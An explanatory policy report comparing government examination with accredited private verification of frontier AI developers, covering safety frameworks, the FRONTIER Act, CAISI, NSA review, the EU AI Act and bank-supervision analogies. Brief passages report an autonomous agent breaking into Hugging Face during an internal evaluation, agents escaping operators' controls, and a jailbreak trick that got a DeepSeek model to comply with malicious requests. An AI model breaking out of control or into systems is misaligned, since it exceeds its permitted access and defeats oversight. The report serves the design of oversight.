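# Who should check frontier AI developers: government examiners or accredited private verifiers?

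## What is being checked, and who could check it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Lawmakers in the United States are trying to decide how outsiders can know whether these companies handle the dangers of their models well. Some want government staff to examine the developers. Others want the government to approve private firms to do it, roughly as private accountants audit companies listed on a stock exchange. A few proposals combine the two.

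Any such law must distinguish frontier developers from everyone else, and American proposals usually do so by the amount of computing used to train a model. The common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which only the largest training runs reach today. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts later fine-tuning towards the total as well as the original training run. Many proposals add a financial test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only developers that also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic has proposed a different test, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), of more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. ARI concedes that computing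 is an imperfect measure of capability, since better training methods let smaller runs match larger ones, and it would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

The central document in these proposals is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it tests its models for severe risks, which test results will lead it to act, and what it will then do. ARI's list of risks includes help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation of people, and models that escape human control. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the bargain behind California's law,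 in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get the power to verify what the developers claim. Most of the current debate is about this power to verify.

### Why a developer's own report is weak evidence

The company that trained a model knows it best, and any outside check will depend heavily on that company's records. But the company's account is hard to rely on by itself.

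The most obvious reason for outside checks is that the developer has a stake in the result. A bad test result can delay a launch or force the company to add costly protections while its rivals carry on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likens self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework" and points to its poor record in other industries.

A developer can mislead readers without lying. Brundage and colleagues observe that readers can rarely learn from public information exactly how a developer ran a test, whether the result carries over to real use, or whether somebody softened or withheld bad findings. A developer might truthfully report that its model failed to produce a working cyberattack, but leave out that the model had one attempt and none of the tools a real attacker would give it.

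Fuller publication would help only so far, because much of the missing detail ought to stay secret. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen would be useful to the wrong people, and a full account of how the model was trained would be useful to competitors. Most readers could not interpret either. Hence the case for an independent expert who sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can use. Outside experts do sometimes get such access now, but under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in there being more of it. The argument about confidential evidence holds up without them.)

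The developer also writes its own framework and, as ARI complains, can revise its commitments at will. If a threshold might delay a product, the developer can raise it before the product is ready and then truthfully say it followed its framework. Publication lets outsiders notice the change but gives them no way to stop it.

### Testing the model and inspecting the company

An outside examiner's work includes model evaluations and practice inspections. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The examiner might, for example, see whether it breaks into a simulated company network. A practice inspection reviews the developer, including its records, staff, security and decisions. The inspector reads test logs, interviews engineers, and finds out who approved a release and what they knew at the time.

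Model evaluation and practice inspection each catch problems that the other misses. A model evaluation can reveal that a model has passed a danger threshold in the framework although the developer took none of the steps it had promised. A practice inspection can show that the developer never ran the tests. Testing the model cannot establish whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore warn against judging a whole company by examining one component in isolation. An assurance examination is an outside check that combines model evaluation with practice inspection to establish whether a developer meets its safety obligations. Authors in this field also call it an audit, an assessment or verification, and do not always mean the same thing by these terms.

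Brundage and colleagues, like ARI, want examiners to look at models that a developer uses only in-house as well as those it sells. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal evaluation that involved an unreleased model. A check confined to released products would have come too late. By September, ARI (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, had cited that summer's incidents in a letter urging the Senate to require independent audits.

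One visit is not enough, because developers keep changing their models, the software around them and their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. ARI proposes scheduled reviews, with extra examinations after a reported incident or a whistleblower's disclosure.

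### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model's skill at cyberattacks before release, and to hold back any model that breaks into 45 or more of 50 simulated company networks. It runs the test on time and on the right version of its new model, which breaks into 40. The developer records the result honestly and releases the model.

The compliance question is whether a developer does what its own safety framework says, and in this case it does. The adequacy question is whether that framework, and what the developer does under it, are good enough by a public standard. In this case they surely are not, because a model that can break into four out of five networks would be very useful to criminals, and the developer set its threshold so high that hardly any model would reach it.

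In this invented example, the same release would have been a breach if the developer had chosen a stricter threshold of 10 networks. An examiner who checks only whether developers keep their promises will therefore be hardest on those that promise most. Developers can see this when they write their frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

Compliance and adequacy also call for different evidence. An examiner can mostly settle compliance from logs, dates and repeated tests. Adequacy needs a standard from outside the company, and any such standard depends on a judgement about how much danger the public should bear. ARI bases its whole plan on this difference. It treats compliance as a technical finding that the government may delegate, and adequacy as a judgement bound up with public policy, which the government must never delegate. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast,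 would give private verifiers a good part of the adequacy question. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and protections "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". People who disagree about private verifiers may therefore have quite different jobs in mind for them.

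In practice, if a framework is loosely worded, an examiner may be unable to check compliance without also judging adequacy, whether or not legislators intended this. For example, if a developer promises only "appropriate" cyber testing, the examiner must decide what testing would be appropriate before determining whether the developer kept its promise.

### Three arrangements

An accredited verifier is a private body that the government has approved to examine developers. Several American texts use the term independent verification organization (IVO), and refer to licensing instead of accreditation. The accreditor is the public authority that approves, supervises and can remove verifiers. Final adjudication is the binding decision on whether a developer has met its obligations, and the penalties or orders that follow. A verifier can report that a developer failed without having any power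 to act on it.

The table sets out the three arrangements in their typical form. It follows the FRONTIER Act for the market and ARI's blueprint for the mixture.

| Arrangement | Who examines | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government examination | Public officials | The law or the government names the agency; the developer has no say | The state, through the agency's budget | The government |
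| Market of accredited verifiers | Private verifiers with a government licence | The developer | The developer | The verifier reports its findings; the Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders |
| Mixture | Government examiners, joined by accredited verifiers where enough good ones exist | The developer picks one verifier for each type of risk; in the last phase the government assigns a second | The state pays its own examiners; developers pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs | The government |

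These columns can vary independently, so calling a system "private" or "public" describes less of its design than it seems to. For instance, a legislature could use only private verifiers and still have the state assign them to developers, which would remove one of the more obvious ways for a developer to find a lenient examiner.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives a fair outline of the tradeoff. Direct government examination has clear lines of responsibility and easier access to classified information, but agencies can be slow, and power over releases invites interference from the White House. Private verifiers might keep pace with the industry and insulate examinations somewhat from politics. But the companies they examine would pay them, and Sexton warns that badly designed rules could make them rubber stamps. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that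 developed and promotes the verifier model, expects competition to improve verifiers' methods and the threat of losing a licence to keep them honest. ARI wants to start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of verifiers today. It would bring in verifiers later, mainly because the work may grow beyond what federal staff can handle.

All three arrangements depend on someone acting on what the examiners find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

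They are also all open to regulatory capture, in which a body meant to check an industry comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. This can happen to a government agency as well as a private verifier.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

Federal testing of frontier models in the United States is voluntary. Developers may submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly bars reading its testing framework as authority for compulsory licensing. Sexton recounts that the government still used export controls ten days after the order to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

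Several states have gone further. California's law on frameworks and incident reports took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's guide for AI developers and their business partners, *United States*. California has since added two laws, one setting up a framework for independent verification organizations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go beyond both, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations, which are still proposals, would have the state set baseline safety standards itself and require developers to undergo independent testing from training through deployment.

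Congress is considering bills of both kinds and has passed none. On the government side, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit covered models to the National Security Agency for review before release. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the testing to the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On the verifier side, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license verifiers and require the largest developers to retain one. Anthropic has circulated a related private draft, under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The sponsors of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, released an outline on 19 November but have not yet published its text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,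 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs' office promises strong government oversight, while her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, speaks of "an outside set of eyes".

Much of this could change within weeks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take over in January, and that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding obligations on third-party audits, but the version Trahan summarized in November would let stricter state laws stand. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain with a Republican still in the White House.

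## How would government examiners examine a developer?

A government examination would start with paperwork. Under ARI's blueprint, each developer files its safety framework with a federal regulator, which publishes it in a catalogue. The developer must set out its tests and thresholds, explain why the tests are good enough, and state when it will notify the government and when it would stop work on a model. It must also name an officer responsible for carrying out the framework. Examiners would therefore arrive knowing what the company had promised and whom to ask about it.

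The regulator would set its own minimum standards and update them on a fixed cycle. Examiners would judge each framework against these standards. New standards could change the technical requirements, but ARI would never let them reduce the public's margin of safety.

### Testers and inspectors

ARI would have separate teams evaluate models and inspect developers' practices. Federal evaluation teams would test models at critical times in their development and use, against both the federal standards and the thresholds in the developer's own framework. ARI does not list these times, but since it counts in-house use as deployment, one should presumably come before the developer's own staff start relying on a new model.

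To test a model well, testers need the exact version that people will use, both with and without its safeguards. They test it without safeguards to estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and with them to estimate what a customer could do. They also need enough attempts, time and software tools to match a determined attacker.

Meanwhile, a dedicated oversight team would examine the developer's safety practices all year round. The team would work partly from confidential quarterly reports on how much of the developer's research AI systems had taken over, including the share of computing used for autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person checks. The developer would have four business days to report any material change between quarterly reports. ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other risk and advance too quickly for any fixed schedule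 of examinations. If a filing looks odd, the regulator can examine the developer.

ARI calls the extra checks that follow an incident or a whistleblower's disclosure "for-cause examinations." Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly, and the law would protect employees who disclose violations. If examiners noticed an imminent severe danger that neither the standards nor the framework covers, they would have to report it at once, which could lead to an emergency order.

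The government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 on the basis of a tip, without an examination procedure to follow. Sexton recounts that another company had found a way around the model's guardrails and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. A standing examination team could have tested the method on Fable 5 and then on rival models of similar ability.

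### One examination, start to finish

A hypothetical developer, Northgate, promises in its framework to test each new model on 100 practical problems that someone making a biological weapon would run into. If a model solves more than 20, Northgate will restrict it to a small group of staff and install a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

Federal testers try the model that Northgate now uses in-house, and it solves 31 problems with no filter stopping it. They can report that the model crossed the threshold and that the promised protection is missing. Northgate replies that the model scored 14 in the company's own test, and that the federal testers must have used better prompts and tools. This could be true, since scores depend on both. The government cannot tell from the test alone whether Northgate's low score came from an honest measurement or a careless one.

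The oversight team finds that the score of 14 is real but dates from six weeks before training finished. Northgate had scheduled a second test, on the finished model, but a manager cancelled it to keep the launch on time. Access logs show that 400 employees have used the model since. If the inspectors had worked alone, they would know only that a test was missed, which Northgate could pass off as a record-keeping lapse because the earlier score was comfortably low.

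Together, the two sets of evidence rebut Northgate's excuses and settle the compliance question. The cancelled test would probably have revealed that the model had crossed the threshold, and because nobody ran the test, 400 people had access to a dangerous model. On adequacy, the examiners might ask why the framework let someone responsible for the launch date cancel a safety test, and whether 20 was a sensible threshold. ARI would have the regulator use the combined findings of such examinations when it next revises the standards, so other developers might soon have to close the same gap.

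If Northgate's next scheduled review were five months away, the unprotected model could stay in use until then. But an engineer who saw the manager cancel the test could bring in the examiners within days.

### Supervision on the banking model

ARI says it models the oversight team on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, but it does not say which features it would copy. The Fed, the US central bank, assigns each of the biggest banking groups its own team of examiners. They follow the bank throughout the year and have often worked in its offices. They read its internal risk reports, meet its managers regularly, and know which problems it promised to fix last year. Specialists join them for closer examinations of particular subjects, such as computer security.

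The Fed also runs horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same practice at several banks and compare the results. This may be the most useful part to copy for AI. There are few written standards for guarding a model against theft, but an examiner who has seen how five companies do it will have a fair idea which ones are careless.

Under a system the Fed adopted in 2018, examiners rate each large bank on its capital, its liquidity (roughly, whether it can pay what it owes on time), and its governance and controls. The four grades run from "broadly meets expectations" down to "deficient-2". Poor grades can limit a bank's ability to enter new businesses or buy other companies, so managers care about them even when no penalty follows.

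The bank learns its grades but may not publish them, and most of the examiners' findings are also confidential. Confidentiality helps a bank be frank with its examiners and avoids frightening depositors, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether examiners found a problem and did nothing about it. The same tradeoff would arise with AI developers.

When examiners find a weakness, they usually first record it as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank must respond with a plan and a timetable, and the examiners later check whether it did the work. If the problem is serious or the bank delays, the Fed can escalate to a written agreement or a cease-and-desist order. Both bind the bank, and the Fed normally makes them public. A bank can contest an order before an administrative judge and then in court, though most settle.

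Bank supervisors can even restrict a bank's growth. In February 2018, after a scandal over accounts that Wells Fargo employees had opened without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025.

Under this pattern, the oversight team would first send Northgate a written finding directing it to test the finished model and restrict access immediately. If Northgate's directors let the 400 employees keep using the model, the regulator would issue a public order. ARI's blueprint has no rating system, but a regulator could add one and, for example, bar a developer with a poor governance grade from deploying new models internally without permission.

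Bank examiners can rely on settled accounting rules and a long record of how banks fail, but examiners of AI developers would have to work out many of their methods as they went. Bank supervision has also failed badly at times, as it did before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

### What American testers do now

No American agency examines AI developers in this way today. CAISI comes closest, but it mainly tests models. Its name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the proposals use the old one. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. It therefore has access to most of the leading American models, but only while the developers agree. Hatheway doubts that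 CAISI is independent of the industry, since it describes itself as the companies' "primary point of contact" in government.

CAISI is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Sexton gives $15 million. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized CAISI. The draft bill it describes, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for three years.

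CAISI's leadership has been unstable. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

CAISI used to publish some of its results. In September 2025, it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models. ABC News reports that by August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The same article cites two unnamed former officials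 who say the White House recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

The center still produces tests and guidance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the center, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models, and the models often answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Any government examiner would need to take the same precaution.

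ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October the center and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling AI agents that break out of their operators' controls during training or testing. The agencies ask developers to share information about such incidents and near-misses, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that sharing it with CAISI is voluntary. ARI would make incident reports compulsory.

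President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second route for government testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period runs up to the partners' access, which may come well before public release.

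According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14. Even under that draft, a developer could have declined to take part. The order's threshold depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at biology would fall outside it. The order also does not provide for inspecting a developer's practices.

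Outsiders can say little about how the scheme works in practice. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not release the document or disclose what measures testers would use or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, it had still not released the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The good reasons for keeping test questions secret hardly apply to the rules for when and how testing happens.

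### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has more money than CAISI and publishes more. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back from general release because of its hacking ability. The institute tested the model in a simulated corporate network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, and the model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not establish that the model could take over a well-protected company.

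This is strong evidence about what a model can do, and it came from a public body with no product to sell. But the institute has no statutory powers, so it tests models only when developers agree to give it access, and it cannot demand their records or order them to change anything. If the institute tested Northgate's model, it could discover the score of 31 but would have no right to see the email in which the manager cancelled the second test.

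The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. To do so, it can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

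The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, including members of a scientific panel that advises it under the Act. The panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert about a risk. Private experts can therefore take part, but the Commission, not the developer, chooses them and decides what to do with their findings.

These powers cover both the model and its paperwork, but they are much closer to a for-cause examination than to the Fed's standing supervision. The Act does not station examiners inside a developer or require the Commission to test every new model before release. The Commission will learn about Northgate's cancelled test only if something first gives it a reason to ask for the test records.

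### A compulsory review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require the NSA to review certain AI models before release. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules for which models the bill covers, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to submit new and substantially modified models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans.

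The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to finish its review. It could extend the review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

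Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about clearances, because a tester who knows which attack methods foreign governments use can look for those specifically. The NSA knows more about these methods than almost anyone. Its expertise in biology is less obvious, so it would probably need help from other agencies there.

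Compared with ARI's plan, the bill mostly provides for model evaluation. NSA staff would see what the developer chose to tell them about its safety tests, but MeriTalk mentions no inspectors who would visit and check. The review also comes before release, so it might miss models that a developer uses only in-house, depending on how the rules define deployment. Northgate's 400 employees could have kept using their model for months before the NSA saw it.

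The deadline is the weakest part of Gottheimer's bill. Months earlier, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected to a similar deadline in a proposal from OpenAI. In June 2026 OpenAI had suggested that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, and that developers be free to proceed if CAISI ran out of time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, replied that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the evaluator has capacity, which makes it weakest when the agency is busiest. The same objection applies equally to Gottheimer's bill, though OpenAI's proposal was also weaker than the bill because CAISI could only recommend changes, which the developer could ignore.

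Suppose five developers each submit four new or substantially modified models a year, and a proper review takes the full 60 days. One team can finish about six reviews a year, so the NSA would need at least four teams for all 20. It would need more if several developers submitted at once, which might well happen when rivals are racing to launch. With only two teams, it would complete about 12 reviews, and the other eight models could be released without a completed review. Developers might learn to submit in busy months, when a review is less likely to be finished.

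Automatic release keeps an agency from blocking a product by doing nothing. Sexton warns that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Khan accepts that there is value in not letting a single government censor block a release, but thinks it dangerous to let a model out because the examiner was too busy. Khan suggests matching the agency's funding to the number of models it must examine, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. Gottheimer's bill has an extension, but automatic release still follows when it runs out. Congress could also start the review period only when a developer has handed over everything the examiners need, so that nobody gains by submitting an incomplete file.

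The bill is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. It would then lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Despite the capacity problem, Khan argues that government assessment could be faster to set up than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. It could also be more independent, because developers would not be paying their examiners, and it would keep the work close to classified information. Governments turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials to handle, as the federal government does for cloud computing services through a programme called FedRAMP. Khan concedes that the volume of AI assessments could grow as model versions and in-house uses multiply, and that a mixture of public and private examiners would then be reasonable.

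Government assessment would still need far more money than it has now. Khan expects the main costs to be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay much more, and secure computing facilities for classified work. Running the tests takes comparatively little computing. CAISI's present budget is $2 million to $3 million for each of the five developers. The June draft bill's $100 million a year would be $20 million for each, although CAISI would have to spend some of that on writing standards and its other duties.

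## How would a market of accredited verifiers work?

A government could license private firms to check developers, and make developers use them, instead of hiring enough examiners itself. The fullest version of this idea is the "regulatory market", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government decide what results it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and then license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but they could choose which one and switch later. A private regulator could write detailed requirements for its clients and fine them, so it would have far more power than an auditor.

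Hadfield and Clark want to avoid two problems. Government agencies lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but if they leave the details to industry, private engineers end up settling questions of public policy, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring system. The public may not even get to read the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that barred them from sharing copies.

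The proposal's main example for frontier models is biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for every developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose methods give "high confidence" that a model does not help non-state groups make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and raise that standard as testing improved.

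In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, proposes that a government commission license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit their members once a year. Developers would choose whether to join. Certified developers would be protected from some tort claims, the lawsuits in which injured people seek compensation. If a customer misused a certified developer's model to hurt someone, the victim could not sue the developer. The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped an internal test and defrauded people.

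Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not compensate everyone who falls for a fraudulent call. He also worries that a single bad ruling, by a judge or jury with no expertise in AI, could set the American industry back by months. But victims would bear the losses under this bargain, and they have no say in whether a developer joins. As a compromise, Ball suggests that the protection could stop at a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or that a court could presume a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

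Fathom has since written model legislation and taken the idea to state legislatures. California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the source of the state's bill on verifiers. Under both the early versions of that bill and the federal FRONTIER Act, an applicant submits a plan for assessing developers. The government approves the plan if it would keep risks acceptable, and the applicant must then follow it.

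### The argument for a market

Supporters start from the claim that agencies know less than developers. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough good engineers, and think that even good engineers would have little incentive to invent new testing methods at a public agency. Ball expects a specialized private body to understand a developer better than an agency would. They are partly right, but the British AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a well-funded public body can do serious work on the newest models.

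A market would also need a capable government. Hadfield and Clark accept that officials must have enough expertise to tell good private regulators from bad ones. They hope to reduce the government's work by having it supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That would be a large reduction in most industries, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so an accreditor might end up supervising as many verifiers as there are developers. It would still avoid doing the examinations itself, but it would have to understand just as many organizations.

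A second reason is that fixed rules become outdated quickly. Ball points out that lawmakers wrote thresholds for AI models before developers began to get large gains from further training after the main run, and many of those thresholds did not cover the resulting models. Developers also change their models almost weekly. If the law sets only the required result, private regulators can update their methods without waiting for a legislature.

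A market of verifiers works best when the government can measure the results. With self-driving cars, for example, it can compare the accident rates of each verifier's clients. With catastrophic risks, the desired result is that nothing happens, so several years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether a verifier was careful or lucky. This is presumably why Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example relies on experts to judge each company's methods. Those experts would need much of the technical knowledge that the government is assumed to lack.

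Competition is supposed to improve verifiers' testing methods. Rival firms would have a reason to invest in faster and cheaper tests, such as software that automatically searches for ways around a model's safeguards. They might also expose one another's cheating. Hadfield and Clark do not want verifiers to compete on how well they protect the public, because the licence should hold them all to the same standard. But if that standard is vague, a verifier could win business by being lenient, since developers choose and pay it.

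Competition also requires enough customers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies could hardly support several regulators, because each regulator needs more than one client and must be at some risk of losing them. A market with five developers would be only slightly larger. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, leaves open whether new firms would appear or existing institutions would divide up the work.

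Lastly, supporters expect verifiers to stay honest because they could lose their licences. Under Ball's proposal, every client of a verifier that lost its licence would immediately lose its legal protection too, so a careful developer would avoid a verifier known for going easy on others. He admits that this is a blunt penalty, and an accreditor might hesitate to use it against a verifier with several important clients. Hadfield and Clark say the threat must be realistic, which means that clients need other verifiers to switch to. If there were only two verifiers, closing one would leave the other with a monopoly.

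### Who would need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is Congress's most detailed proposal for such a market. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. They describe it as a single national standard with heavier duties for bigger developers.

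The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires only "very large" developers to have a licensed verifier. These are frontier developers that, over the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The figures include affiliated companies, so Google could not avoid the requirement by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with few sales. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period.

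A company counts as large or very large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. An independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but had not started selling anything would be neither. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, but nobody from outside would have to examine it. This gap is odd because the bill otherwise covers risks from models that developers use only in-house.

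The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of contribution count, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control. The verifier has to judge whether the developer's protections are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

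Deciding whether a model's benefits justify its risks is difficult, and only partly a technical matter. A model might speed up the search for new medicines and also make it slightly easier to start an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could agree on both effects and still disagree about whether the benefits were worth it. Hadfield and Clark want the government to settle such tradeoffs and leave private regulators to find the best methods. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a general formula and lets them propose their own benchmarks for applying it. The government keeps some control because it approves those benchmarks and can set minimum requirements for assessments.

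### What a verifier must show

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would have to explain which benchmarks and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them. It would also have to list its subcontractors and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

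A verifier may hire specialists for part of an assessment, but it remains responsible for their work. A firm that is good at testing cyberattacks could bring in biologists instead of building its own laboratory. This might help more firms enter the market, although several verifiers could rely on the same few biologists.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

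### One assessment cycle

Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical developer that cancelled its second biology test, is very large and has hired a licensed verifier called Tern. Tern can ask for unredacted records, access to Northgate's systems, and interviews with its staff. Northgate must promptly provide whatever is reasonably necessary. It may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If anything important limits Tern's access, Tern must say so in its report.

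Tern must report at least every six months and may choose to report more often. On 1 March it sends its assessment to Northgate and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Northgate cannot keep a finished report from the government. A senior person at Tern signs it and certifies that it is accurate, leaves out nothing material, and comes from a qualified team without conflicts of interest.

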